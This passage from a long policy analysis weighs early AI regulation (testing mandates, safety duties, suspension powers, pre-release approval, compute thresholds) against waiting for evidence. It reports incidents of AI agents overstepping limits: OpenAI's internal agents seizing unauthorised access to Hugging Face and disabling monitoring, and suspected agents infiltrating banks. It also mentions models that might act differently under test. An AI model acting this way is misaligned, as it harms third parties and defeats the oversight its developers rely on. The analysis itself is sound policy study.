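A presidential order from June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Cohen and colleagues see this as an added danger for developers. But the order creates no new crime, so a prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access. The title of the relevant section refers to "criminal actors", and elsewhere the order praises the AI industry and rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory licence.

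Arizona has gone further. On 18 November its attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She didn't name the other companies or the banks, and she has announced no charges. Her office is investigating whether companies are committing ongoing violations of state law. That could be an easier case than one about what happened in July, because a developer that keeps running agents it knows are getting into banks can't claim to be surprised.

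### Which harms criminal law handles well

Of the five kinds of harm, criminal law deals best with deliberate misuse by a third party, provided the police can reach the offender and the threat of prison deters him. It does much less for an injured user when nobody intended the injury, as in most of the chatbot suicide cases. It can punish a particular fraud or fake image, but not diffuse social harm such as a loss of public trust. When a model acts without authorisation, a prosecution is probably realistic only if somebody at the company knew and let it continue.

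Criminal law is only partly suited to preventing mass-casualty harm. Federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a pathogen as a weapon, so the police can act before an attack. But they have to learn of the plan first, and a chatbot company may have the only evidence. If the danger comes from a careless developer instead, a conviction would be deserved but would do little good after thousands of deaths.

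Legislators can reduce the need to prove a defendant's state of mind. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats got into food in one of its warehouses, although he hadn't intended it and had told subordinates to deal with it. Prosecutors didn't have to prove intent or show that anyone had fallen ill, because Congress had already made it illegal to store food in those conditions. Federal law has no comparable rule about the conditions in which a company may test a frontier model.

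## The argument for acting before harm is visible

Congress could ban rats from food warehouses because everybody already knew what rats do to food. Nobody has that kind of experience with frontier models, so people who want binding rules for them have to argue from harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Their argument has four premises:

- Some harms are irreversible, or too large for anyone to compensate.
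- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and they spread once a model is out.
- Harm can arise during a company's internal tests, before it has a product to sell.
- Legal remedies take years.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They expected voluntary measures wouldn't be enough and that governments would have to make companies meet safety standards, but also warned against regulating too much.

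Even if all four premises are true, binding rules are a good idea only if somebody can write a rule in advance that prevents more harm than it causes. Most critics accept some of the premises but dispute that anyone can write such a rule.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A court can make a company pay for a stolen database, but money can't make up for a million deaths, and no company could afford the damages. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that AI outside human control could cause mass deaths and even human extinction. It's hard to deny that courts would be useless after such a catastrophe, but people disagree about whether one is likely enough to plan for.

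In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a disaster caused by an AI turning on its makers a "speculative" risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The true risk from the asteroid may have been zero all along, and research may show the same about the AI disaster.

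This describes the risk fairly, but it isn't much of a reason to wait. If a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid took five years to build, a sensible government would start before the astronomers had finished measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that a spacecraft only costs money, while a licence for AI limits people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

Delay can also cause deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress but mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new model would lead to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a rule delays both by six months. The delay would cause 50,000 deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the rule would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills 5 million people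 by one percentage point.

The real loss might be smaller. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload it with new candidates. If trials are the bottleneck, a slightly slower supply of candidates does patients little harm. A government can also lift a rule that turns out to be causing deaths, whereas extinction is irreversible.

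### Abilities that appear suddenly and spread

Language models improve fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power, but Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, seemed to improve suddenly. If a dangerous ability did the same, a developer could train what it thought was an ordinary new model and get one that could help design a weapon.

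They acknowledged that researchers dispute these jumps. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way people score tests. Suppose a model passes an arithmetic test only if it gets all five digits right. If its accuracy on each digit rises gradually from 50% to 90%, its pass rate jumps from 3% to 59%. Evaluators might therefore see a jump coming if they measure the individual steps. But many dangerous tasks are also all or nothing. A recipe for a pathogen is useless if one step is wrong, so a model that improves gradually can still become dangerous quite suddenly.

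People also discover abilities after release. Users found that they could make a model much better at some problems by telling it to think step by step. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained on insecure computer code, which then began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. This supports the premise that abilities can go unnoticed before release, but it also weakens the case for relying on pre-release tests, since testers would not have thought to check a coding model's marriage advice.

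Once people can download a model, nobody can recall it. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The next month a team at Stanford used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Other capabilities have spread more slowly. Outsiders took about two years to reproduce DeepMind's protein-folding system, AlphaFold 2.

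Kapoor and Narayanan agree that capabilities spread fast, but they draw the opposite conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that if rivals and freely available models catch up within months, holding back a model gains only those months, and governments would need increasingly harsh controls to gain more time.

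How much a head start of a few months helps depends on the danger. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, defenders who get it three months early can repair many of them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help in this way. Three months helps much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to prepare. A restriction would have to last for years to protect people from a pathogen, and it might be impossible to maintain that long.

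### Harm before there is a product

Most of the early debate was about what happens when a company releases a model. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the July attack was driven mainly by a research model it used only internally. A test required before release would have come too late, and there was no product to recall.

This premise has the best evidence of the four because the harm has already happened and the premise doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. But it supports only fairly narrow rules about how developers contain and monitor their own models. It doesn't justify keeping a harmless chatbot off the market.

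The attack also counts against part of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a company would make an AI system prove itself in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips tried to steal them, they argued, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had entrusted to them. They did this during testing, when developers are supposed to catch such behaviour, and OpenAI didn't shut them down at once because it missed the warning signs.

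### Nine doublings in one lawsuit

METR, one of the groups that investigated the attack, also measures how long a task AI models can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2026 both the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling about every four months.

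Suppose a lawsuit takes three years, less time than the Los Angeles social media litigation took to reach its first verdict. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it will double nine times during the lawsuit, a 512-fold increase. If the best model could do a one-hour task when the victim sued, the best model at the time of the verdict could do a 512-hour task, which is about three months of full-time work.

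This calculation is only illustrative. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. If the length doubled every seven months instead, roughly the trend from 2019 to 2025, it would grow only about 35-fold in three years. A 512-fold increase in task length also wouldn't make a model 512 times as dangerous.

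Courts can sometimes act much faster, as in the stalking case, but only if someone knows about the danger and asks for an order.

Rapid progress also makes it hard to write rules in advance, because a statute that Congress passes today would be nine doublings out of date in three years. Leicht observes in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU's AI Act kept aiming at the technology of the day, which then changed. He adds that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied on computing-power thresholds that would have made the most advanced models hard to classify a year later. So rapid progress is a better argument for an agency that can change its rules quickly than for a detailed statute.

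### Waiting for evidence

Many opponents of early rules say lawmakers should act on evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless, and if they wait for proof, they may be unprepared.

Another difficulty is that much of the evidence about AI comes from the companies that a law would regulate, as Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Tobacco companies showed how long an industry can hold off a law by demanding more proof. If lawmakers set a high standard of proof without requiring companies to reveal what they know, they give companies a reason not to look for evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence.

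Hadfield argues that a regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but outsiders can't reproduce the training of the largest AI models, and the people who know most about them are bound to secrecy. She proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially report what they know about the risks. This transparency requirement would be useful to people who think it's too early to regulate, because it would help them find out when it's time to do so.

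Amodei's views changed as the evidence did. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. In 2025 his company supported transparency laws, and in June 2026 he wrote that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. By November he was proposing legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

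This history supports both sides. A strict law passed in 2023 might well have addressed the wrong problem, so waiting had some value. But Amodei also thinks the government's first steps are at least a year behind the technology, and Congress may need several more years to pass a law.

His motives are disputed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. According to WLRN, President Trump found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". Karpf's worry is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show whether rules are necessary.

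### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think lawsuits are enough either. They agree with the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens that precautionary rules are a poor fit for AI because nobody can reliably assess its risks before people use it. They think liability works better, but it is often unclear what caused a harm, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

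They prefer **resilience**, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an attack or accident wherever it comes from. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software companies can pay people who report flaws. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements, because these help whether or not AI becomes extremely powerful.

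Their best example is computer security. On the early internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Engineers responded by building better browsers and operating systems and testing software automatically, and governments didn't restrict computers. Some of the automatic tools find flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them, yet defenders have benefited more than attackers.

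The Hugging Face attack gives some support to critics of acting before harm is visible, because a rule meant to stop attackers got in the way of a victim. The company detected the intruders and shut them out itself. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that it turned to Chinese models for its defence because it couldn't use American frontier models, whose cybersecurity abilities the Trump administration had made developers limit before release.

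But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security engineers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are much less prepared, and that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet. They also admit that governments have done little about resilience so far, because it takes money and cooperation between many agencies. A country that can't organise better defences in time may have to fall back on restrictions, even if they are the worse policy.

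Some resilience measures are also pre-emptive rules. For example, a law requiring DNA companies to screen every order would bind them before anyone was hurt. It would put the burden on an industry other than AI, where officials know fairly precisely what they want to stop. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly against restricting AI models, and it is compatible with many rules about what people can do with a model's advice.

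### Permissionless innovation and mistakes that last

Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, made the best-known general case against early rules in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show convincingly that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise, through the courts, competition and changing habits. He thinks governments that make policy for the worst outcome they can imagine will prevent the best ones. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), he would have the government enforce existing laws on AI and encourage voluntary standards.

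Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation has an exception for serious harm, so much of the dispute is about who has the burden of proof. Neither developers nor critics can prove whether a new model is safe or dangerous, so the side with that burden tends to lose. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody wants permissionless innovation in nuclear weapons, and that people who apply the principle to AI usually doubt that AI will become very powerful.

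Dean Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him, but he still considers most proposals for governing it premature. Ball wrote the transparency proposal with Kokotajlo and later worked in the White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan. He told 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, that he fears we will "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". The Alexander Hamilton Institute reported that he had earlier called it "backwards" to punish developers for bad outcomes before there are technical standards for a properly working model. He thinks a legislature that writes the law first will turn its guesses into requirements.

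Lawmakers have often guessed wrong about new technologies. Britain's "red flag" law held early motor vehicles to walking pace, and Parliament didn't repeal it until 1896, as AEI recounts. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, but personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock add that strict rules on nuclear power may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept burning coal and breathing the smoke. Lawfare concludes that premature rules do more damage than further study, because lawmakers find them hard to correct. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recommends relying on the common law, whose general rules predate the technologies they govern and adapt to new ones case by case.

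These examples are selective, however, and such lists rarely include rules that quietly prevented a disaster. Early rules don't always last either. Vermont passed its own red flag law in 1894 and repealed it two years later. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health set strict rules for the genetic engineering it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as experiments turned out to be safer than scientists had feared. The agency could change them without a vote in Congress.

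Ball now supports some restraint. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes him saying that he signed a 2026 letter calling for slower AI development. Ball has in mind a temporary slowdown, with progress still faster than it is today.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Waiting can be sensible even when a danger may be real. Suppose a new type of model has a 10% chance of being dangerous (all these numbers are invented). If it is dangerous, it has a 20% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, or an expected $20 billion of damage a year. A rule would prevent the accident but cost $5 billion a year in delayed benefits. After one year, research will show whether the danger is real. The table gives the expected cost of four policies.

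| Policy | Year 1 | Years 2–4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and pass a rule at once if the danger is real | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Pass a rule now, and repeal it after a year if the danger isn't real | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Wait, and take three more years to pass a rule | $2 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| Pass a rule now, and never repeal it | $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |

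Waiting is the best policy if lawmakers can act quickly once they know more. If they would then need three more years to act, it's better to start with a rule, as long as they can repeal it. The worst policy is a permanent rule, which is what Ball and Thierer fear. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, which suggests that waiting in the United States would realistically mean acting slowly.

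The size of the accident matters even more. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, waiting a year would cost $21.5 billion even if lawmakers then acted immediately, while the permanent rule would still cost $20 billion. This is why people who worry about catastrophes are willing to accept rules that may turn out to be mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the whole calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters, and experts' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have calculated the right policy, and equally to anyone who claims that waiting is safe.

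Winter and Bullock suggest a way to improve the odds without knowing the probabilities. They oppose strict rules for now, but they want governments to spend heavily on hiring experts, gathering information and preparing flexible legal powers. This takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. In the table, this preparation would cut the cost of waiting from $8 billion towards $3.5 billion, but it wouldn't help if the first clear evidence were the catastrophe itself.

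### What the 2026 incidents show

People who trust disclosure and the courts can see the Hugging Face attack as a timely warning. Nobody died, and the victim stopped the attack. Within months, OpenAI asked California for a tougher law, Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, and six companies signed the White House accord. If people learn from small accidents how to avoid large ones, there is less need to guess at rules in advance.

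This reading assumes that small accidents will keep coming before large ones, and that somebody will notice them. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that in July the victim noticed the hack first, and suspected an AI agent before learning whose it was. We know only about the accidents that somebody detected, so we can't tell from them how many went undetected. A more capable model might also leave fewer traces.

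It also assumes that companies fix the underlying problem rather than just the particular vulnerability. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. In October OpenAI was still reporting that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. If the agents Arizona is investigating got into banks after July, the warning wasn't enough to prevent it.

On the other reading, the incidents show that developers lost control of their models without knowing it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days, so OpenAI had plenty of chances to notice. Amodei thinks a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

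This reading of the attack assumes that OpenAI's ignorance was typical of the industry and not one company's lapse. The title of *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, suggests a problem that better management could fix. But Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however careful their operators are. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some of these systems, including nuclear power.

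People who argue for acting before harm is visible must also assume that damage will grow with the models' abilities faster than defences improve. Amodei's forecast is useful because it will be easy to check by September 2027, though a year without visible harm could mean either that he was wrong or that companies took his advice.

Finally, the argument for acting early assumes that a rule would have caught what OpenAI missed. An inspector might also have missed the flaw in the test environment, but a rule could probably have made OpenAI respond to the alert on 27 June, because responding required only enough staff and a deadline.

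If learning from accidents works, then over the next few years developers should start to find escaped agents before the victims do, and the same kind of failure should stop recurring at one company after another. If it doesn't work, companies will keep learning about their own agents' attacks from the victims.

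## How testing, approval and stop powers work, and what they cost

A government has four main ways to act before an escaped AI agent harms someone. From weakest to strongest, it can make developers test their models, make them meet a safety standard, suspend a model that looks dangerous, or make every new model wait for approval. California's SB 53 does none of these. The stronger measures do more harm when the government turns out to be wrong.

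### Required testing

Testing rules usually apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The developer must test for particular dangers, or pay someone else to, and keep the results. A testing rule alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a model after alarming results. But it would close a gap in SB 53, under which a company has little to disclose about a danger it never assesses.

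The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

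Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft U.S. federal bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test for serious risks, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models.

### A duty to be safe enough

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and get an outside audit every year. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" (broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage). The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable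 risk of such harm.

SB 1047 would have added to negligence law, which also requires reasonable care, by allowing earlier lawsuits. A victim can usually sue for negligence only after an injury, while the bill would have let the attorney general sue over a breach that put public safety at imminent risk. A judge would then have decided whether the company had been careful enough, mostly from the company's own plans and test results.

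The leading federal bill uses a different standard. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier, a private organisation, would report at least every six months on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

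Requiring only that a model's benefits exceed its expected harm is a weak test, because a company can pass it without taking worthwhile precautions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and $20 billion of expected catastrophic damage, and that a $1 billion precaution would cut the expected damage to $5 billion. The model passes without the precaution, because $100 billion is more than $20 billion. A court applying ordinary negligence law would probably expect the company to spend the $1 billion, since that would prevent $15 billion of expected harm.

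The bill also doesn't directly require a developer to meet the standard. It would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier or respond to the verifier's report, but it contains no fine for failing to meet the standard. The Commerce Department could fix this, because the bill directs it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

### A power to suspend

The European Commission has been able to suspend general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office first asks a developer for documents. If the response isn't good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission can then demand corrections and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover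 or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some were about safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers yet, so nobody knows how fast it would act in an emergency.

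The United States has no such law, but its government has stopped a frontier model anyway. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

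Ten days before that order, the president signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licence for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration has in effect created one. LawAI, a legal research institute, largely agrees. It says whether the later order was wise depends on whom one believes about the vulnerability behind it, and concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework. Even people who dislike regulation might agree, since under a statute companies would at least know in advance what can get a model suspended.

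The FRONTIER Act sets out a procedure for this:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there isn't time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It can cover training and internal use as well as release. Until a final order replaces it, a court can hear only constitutional objections.
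3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and is renewable. A federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to 10 years in prison.

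Read literally, the bill treats a catastrophic risk as imminent if the risk exists now, even if the disaster itself isn't close. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk, which is similar to SB 53's, only requires the risk to be foreseeable and material.

The bill would also have settled whether OpenAI had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has 72 hours to report it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, argues that the government would therefore learn of many incidents but could act only on very large ones. That seems too pessimistic, because the secretary could use a small incident as evidence of a much larger risk. But a court might read "imminent" more strictly.

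Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only after persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

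In a clear emergency, going to a judge first might delay the government by only a day or two, since courts can issue temporary orders very quickly. The difference matters more when the evidence is doubtful. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can stay suspended for weeks before a judge looks at the evidence, while under Anthropic's draft it stays available until the government has proved its case. Involving a judge would also make it harder for a commerce secretary to punish a company the president dislikes. That worry is plausible because the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon when it stopped the company's models in June.

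| | Who can stop a model | What they have to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A judge, if the attorney general sues | A breach that did harm or put public safety at imminent risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Roughly, a breach of the act or a serious large-scale risk | In force, with no known suspension |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Introduced, but apparently no committee vote |
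| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk above the same figures, from three listed causes | Not introduced |

The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, but Lau and colleagues say Trahan may now go ahead with a revised version without him. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

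None of these powers would do much about a model that people have already downloaded.

### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, every model stays off the market until an official approves it. The usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, a 1938 law required drug companies to show the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. Since 1962 they have also had to show that it works.

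*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes drug approval as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company tests a molecule on animals, then on a few healthy people, then on larger groups of patients. It sends the results to the FDA, which approves or refuses the drug and can later order more trials or take it off the market. Because the FDA is harder to satisfy than a company's own managers, companies test more than they otherwise would. They also have a strong reason to behave well, since most of their future profits depend on drugs the FDA hasn't approved yet.

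Drug approval works partly because a drug company makes a claim that doctors can test, such as that a pill lowers blood pressure. People mostly agree on what to measure, and researchers know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage. If 3,000 patients take the pill and none has liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The pill that patients buy also contains the same molecule that the company tested.

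A frontier model lacks most of this. Its developer doesn't claim a single use for it, and no agreed measurement would show that it won't escape. Testers could run 3,000 trials without seeing an escape, but those trials wouldn't be a random sample of what users will ask, and the model might behave differently if it recognised a test. The product also changes when the developer updates it or a customer connects it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell add that it may harm people who never used it, and that several companies may share the work of building and running it.

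Carpenter and Ezell think approval works best when a regulator can identify and watch a manageable number of companies. Only five to ten American companies develop frontier models, so in this respect approval suits AI better than it suits medicine. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would work badly for AI, but that governments could experiment and learn.

Poor tests aren't a decisive objection to requiring approval, because drug trials improved while the FDA was demanding them. A legislature could start by making approval depend only on a danger that is fairly easy to measure, such as a model helping novices make a pathogen. Testers can check for this by comparing people who use the model with people who don't.

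No leading bill in Congress requires approval for each new model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would go further than approval, banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

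### Approving the harmful and blocking the useful

An approval agency can mistakenly let through something harmful, as the FDA did in 1999 with the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and stayed on sale for five years. It can also mistakenly block something useful, so that people who would have benefited go without it.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous (all numbers are invented). Each dangerous model the agency approves does $10 billion of harm, and each safe one it blocks costs $1 billion in lost benefits. A lenient agency blocks 3 of the 5 dangerous models and 2 safe ones. A strict agency uses the same tests but requires better results, so it blocks 4 dangerous models and 19 safe ones.

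| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Total cost | Total cost if each dangerous model does $100 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 5 | 0 | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Lenient agency | 2 | 2 | $22 billion | $202 billion |
| Strict agency | 1 | 19 | $29 billion | $119 billion |
| Agency with better tests | 1 | 2 | $12 billion | $102 billion |

Either agency is better than none in this example, but which is better depends on how bad the harm is. The strict agency also blocks 23 models, only 4 of which are dangerous, so most of the companies it turns away have a legitimate complaint. Making an agency stricter or more lenient only trades one mistake for the other, approving dangerous models or blocking safe ones. Better tests reduce the total damage from both mistakes however bad the harm is, which is a good reason to spend money on them before giving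 anybody a veto.

An agency may not weigh approving a bad product and delaying a good one equally. Officials have a personal reason to be too strict, because the victims of a bad drug are publicly identified, while most people who die waiting for a good one never know it could have saved them. With AI, the pressure could go either way, because a developer whose model is worth billions of dollars a month would complain loudly about any delay.

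### Thresholds that age

Most of these laws use training computation to decide which models they cover. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain why that measure goes out of date. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it uses more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Computation also keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually starts to cover ordinary models that nobody worries about.

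Companies can also dispute which operations count toward a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to have an old model write practice problems and 8 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. Together these exceed a threshold of 10^26, but the training alone doesn't. A company near the threshold has a reason to choose the counting method that keeps it below, and regulators could waste a lot of time checking its count.

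Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation as computation gets cheaper, but it couldn't lower them if smaller models became dangerous. LawAI, commenting on a draft of the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended using computation only as a first filter, combining it with tests of what a model can do, and having a competent body keep the definition current.

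Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI developers rather than individual models. Their law would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. It could cover all of the developer's activities, including how it protects its secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their risky products also change quickly. The approach is promising because a company can redesign a model to stay below a model-based threshold, but it can hardly stay at the frontier without spending billions of dollars.

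The main weakness of regulating companies is that a dangerous model might come from a small one. Somebody could download a powerful model and remove its safeguards very cheaply. The proposal isn't meant to be enough by itself, and it is aimed at new risks, which will probably appear first at the biggest developers.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, starting with computation and then sorting developers by revenue and spending. A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing wouldn't count even as a "large" developer. It would need neither a verifier nor an annual audit, though it would still have to report incidents and obey an emergency order.

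### Regulators who know less than the companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to the government's lack of technical expertise. An official who doesn't understand a safety test can't tell a good result from a meaningless one, and may simply accept the company's explanation.

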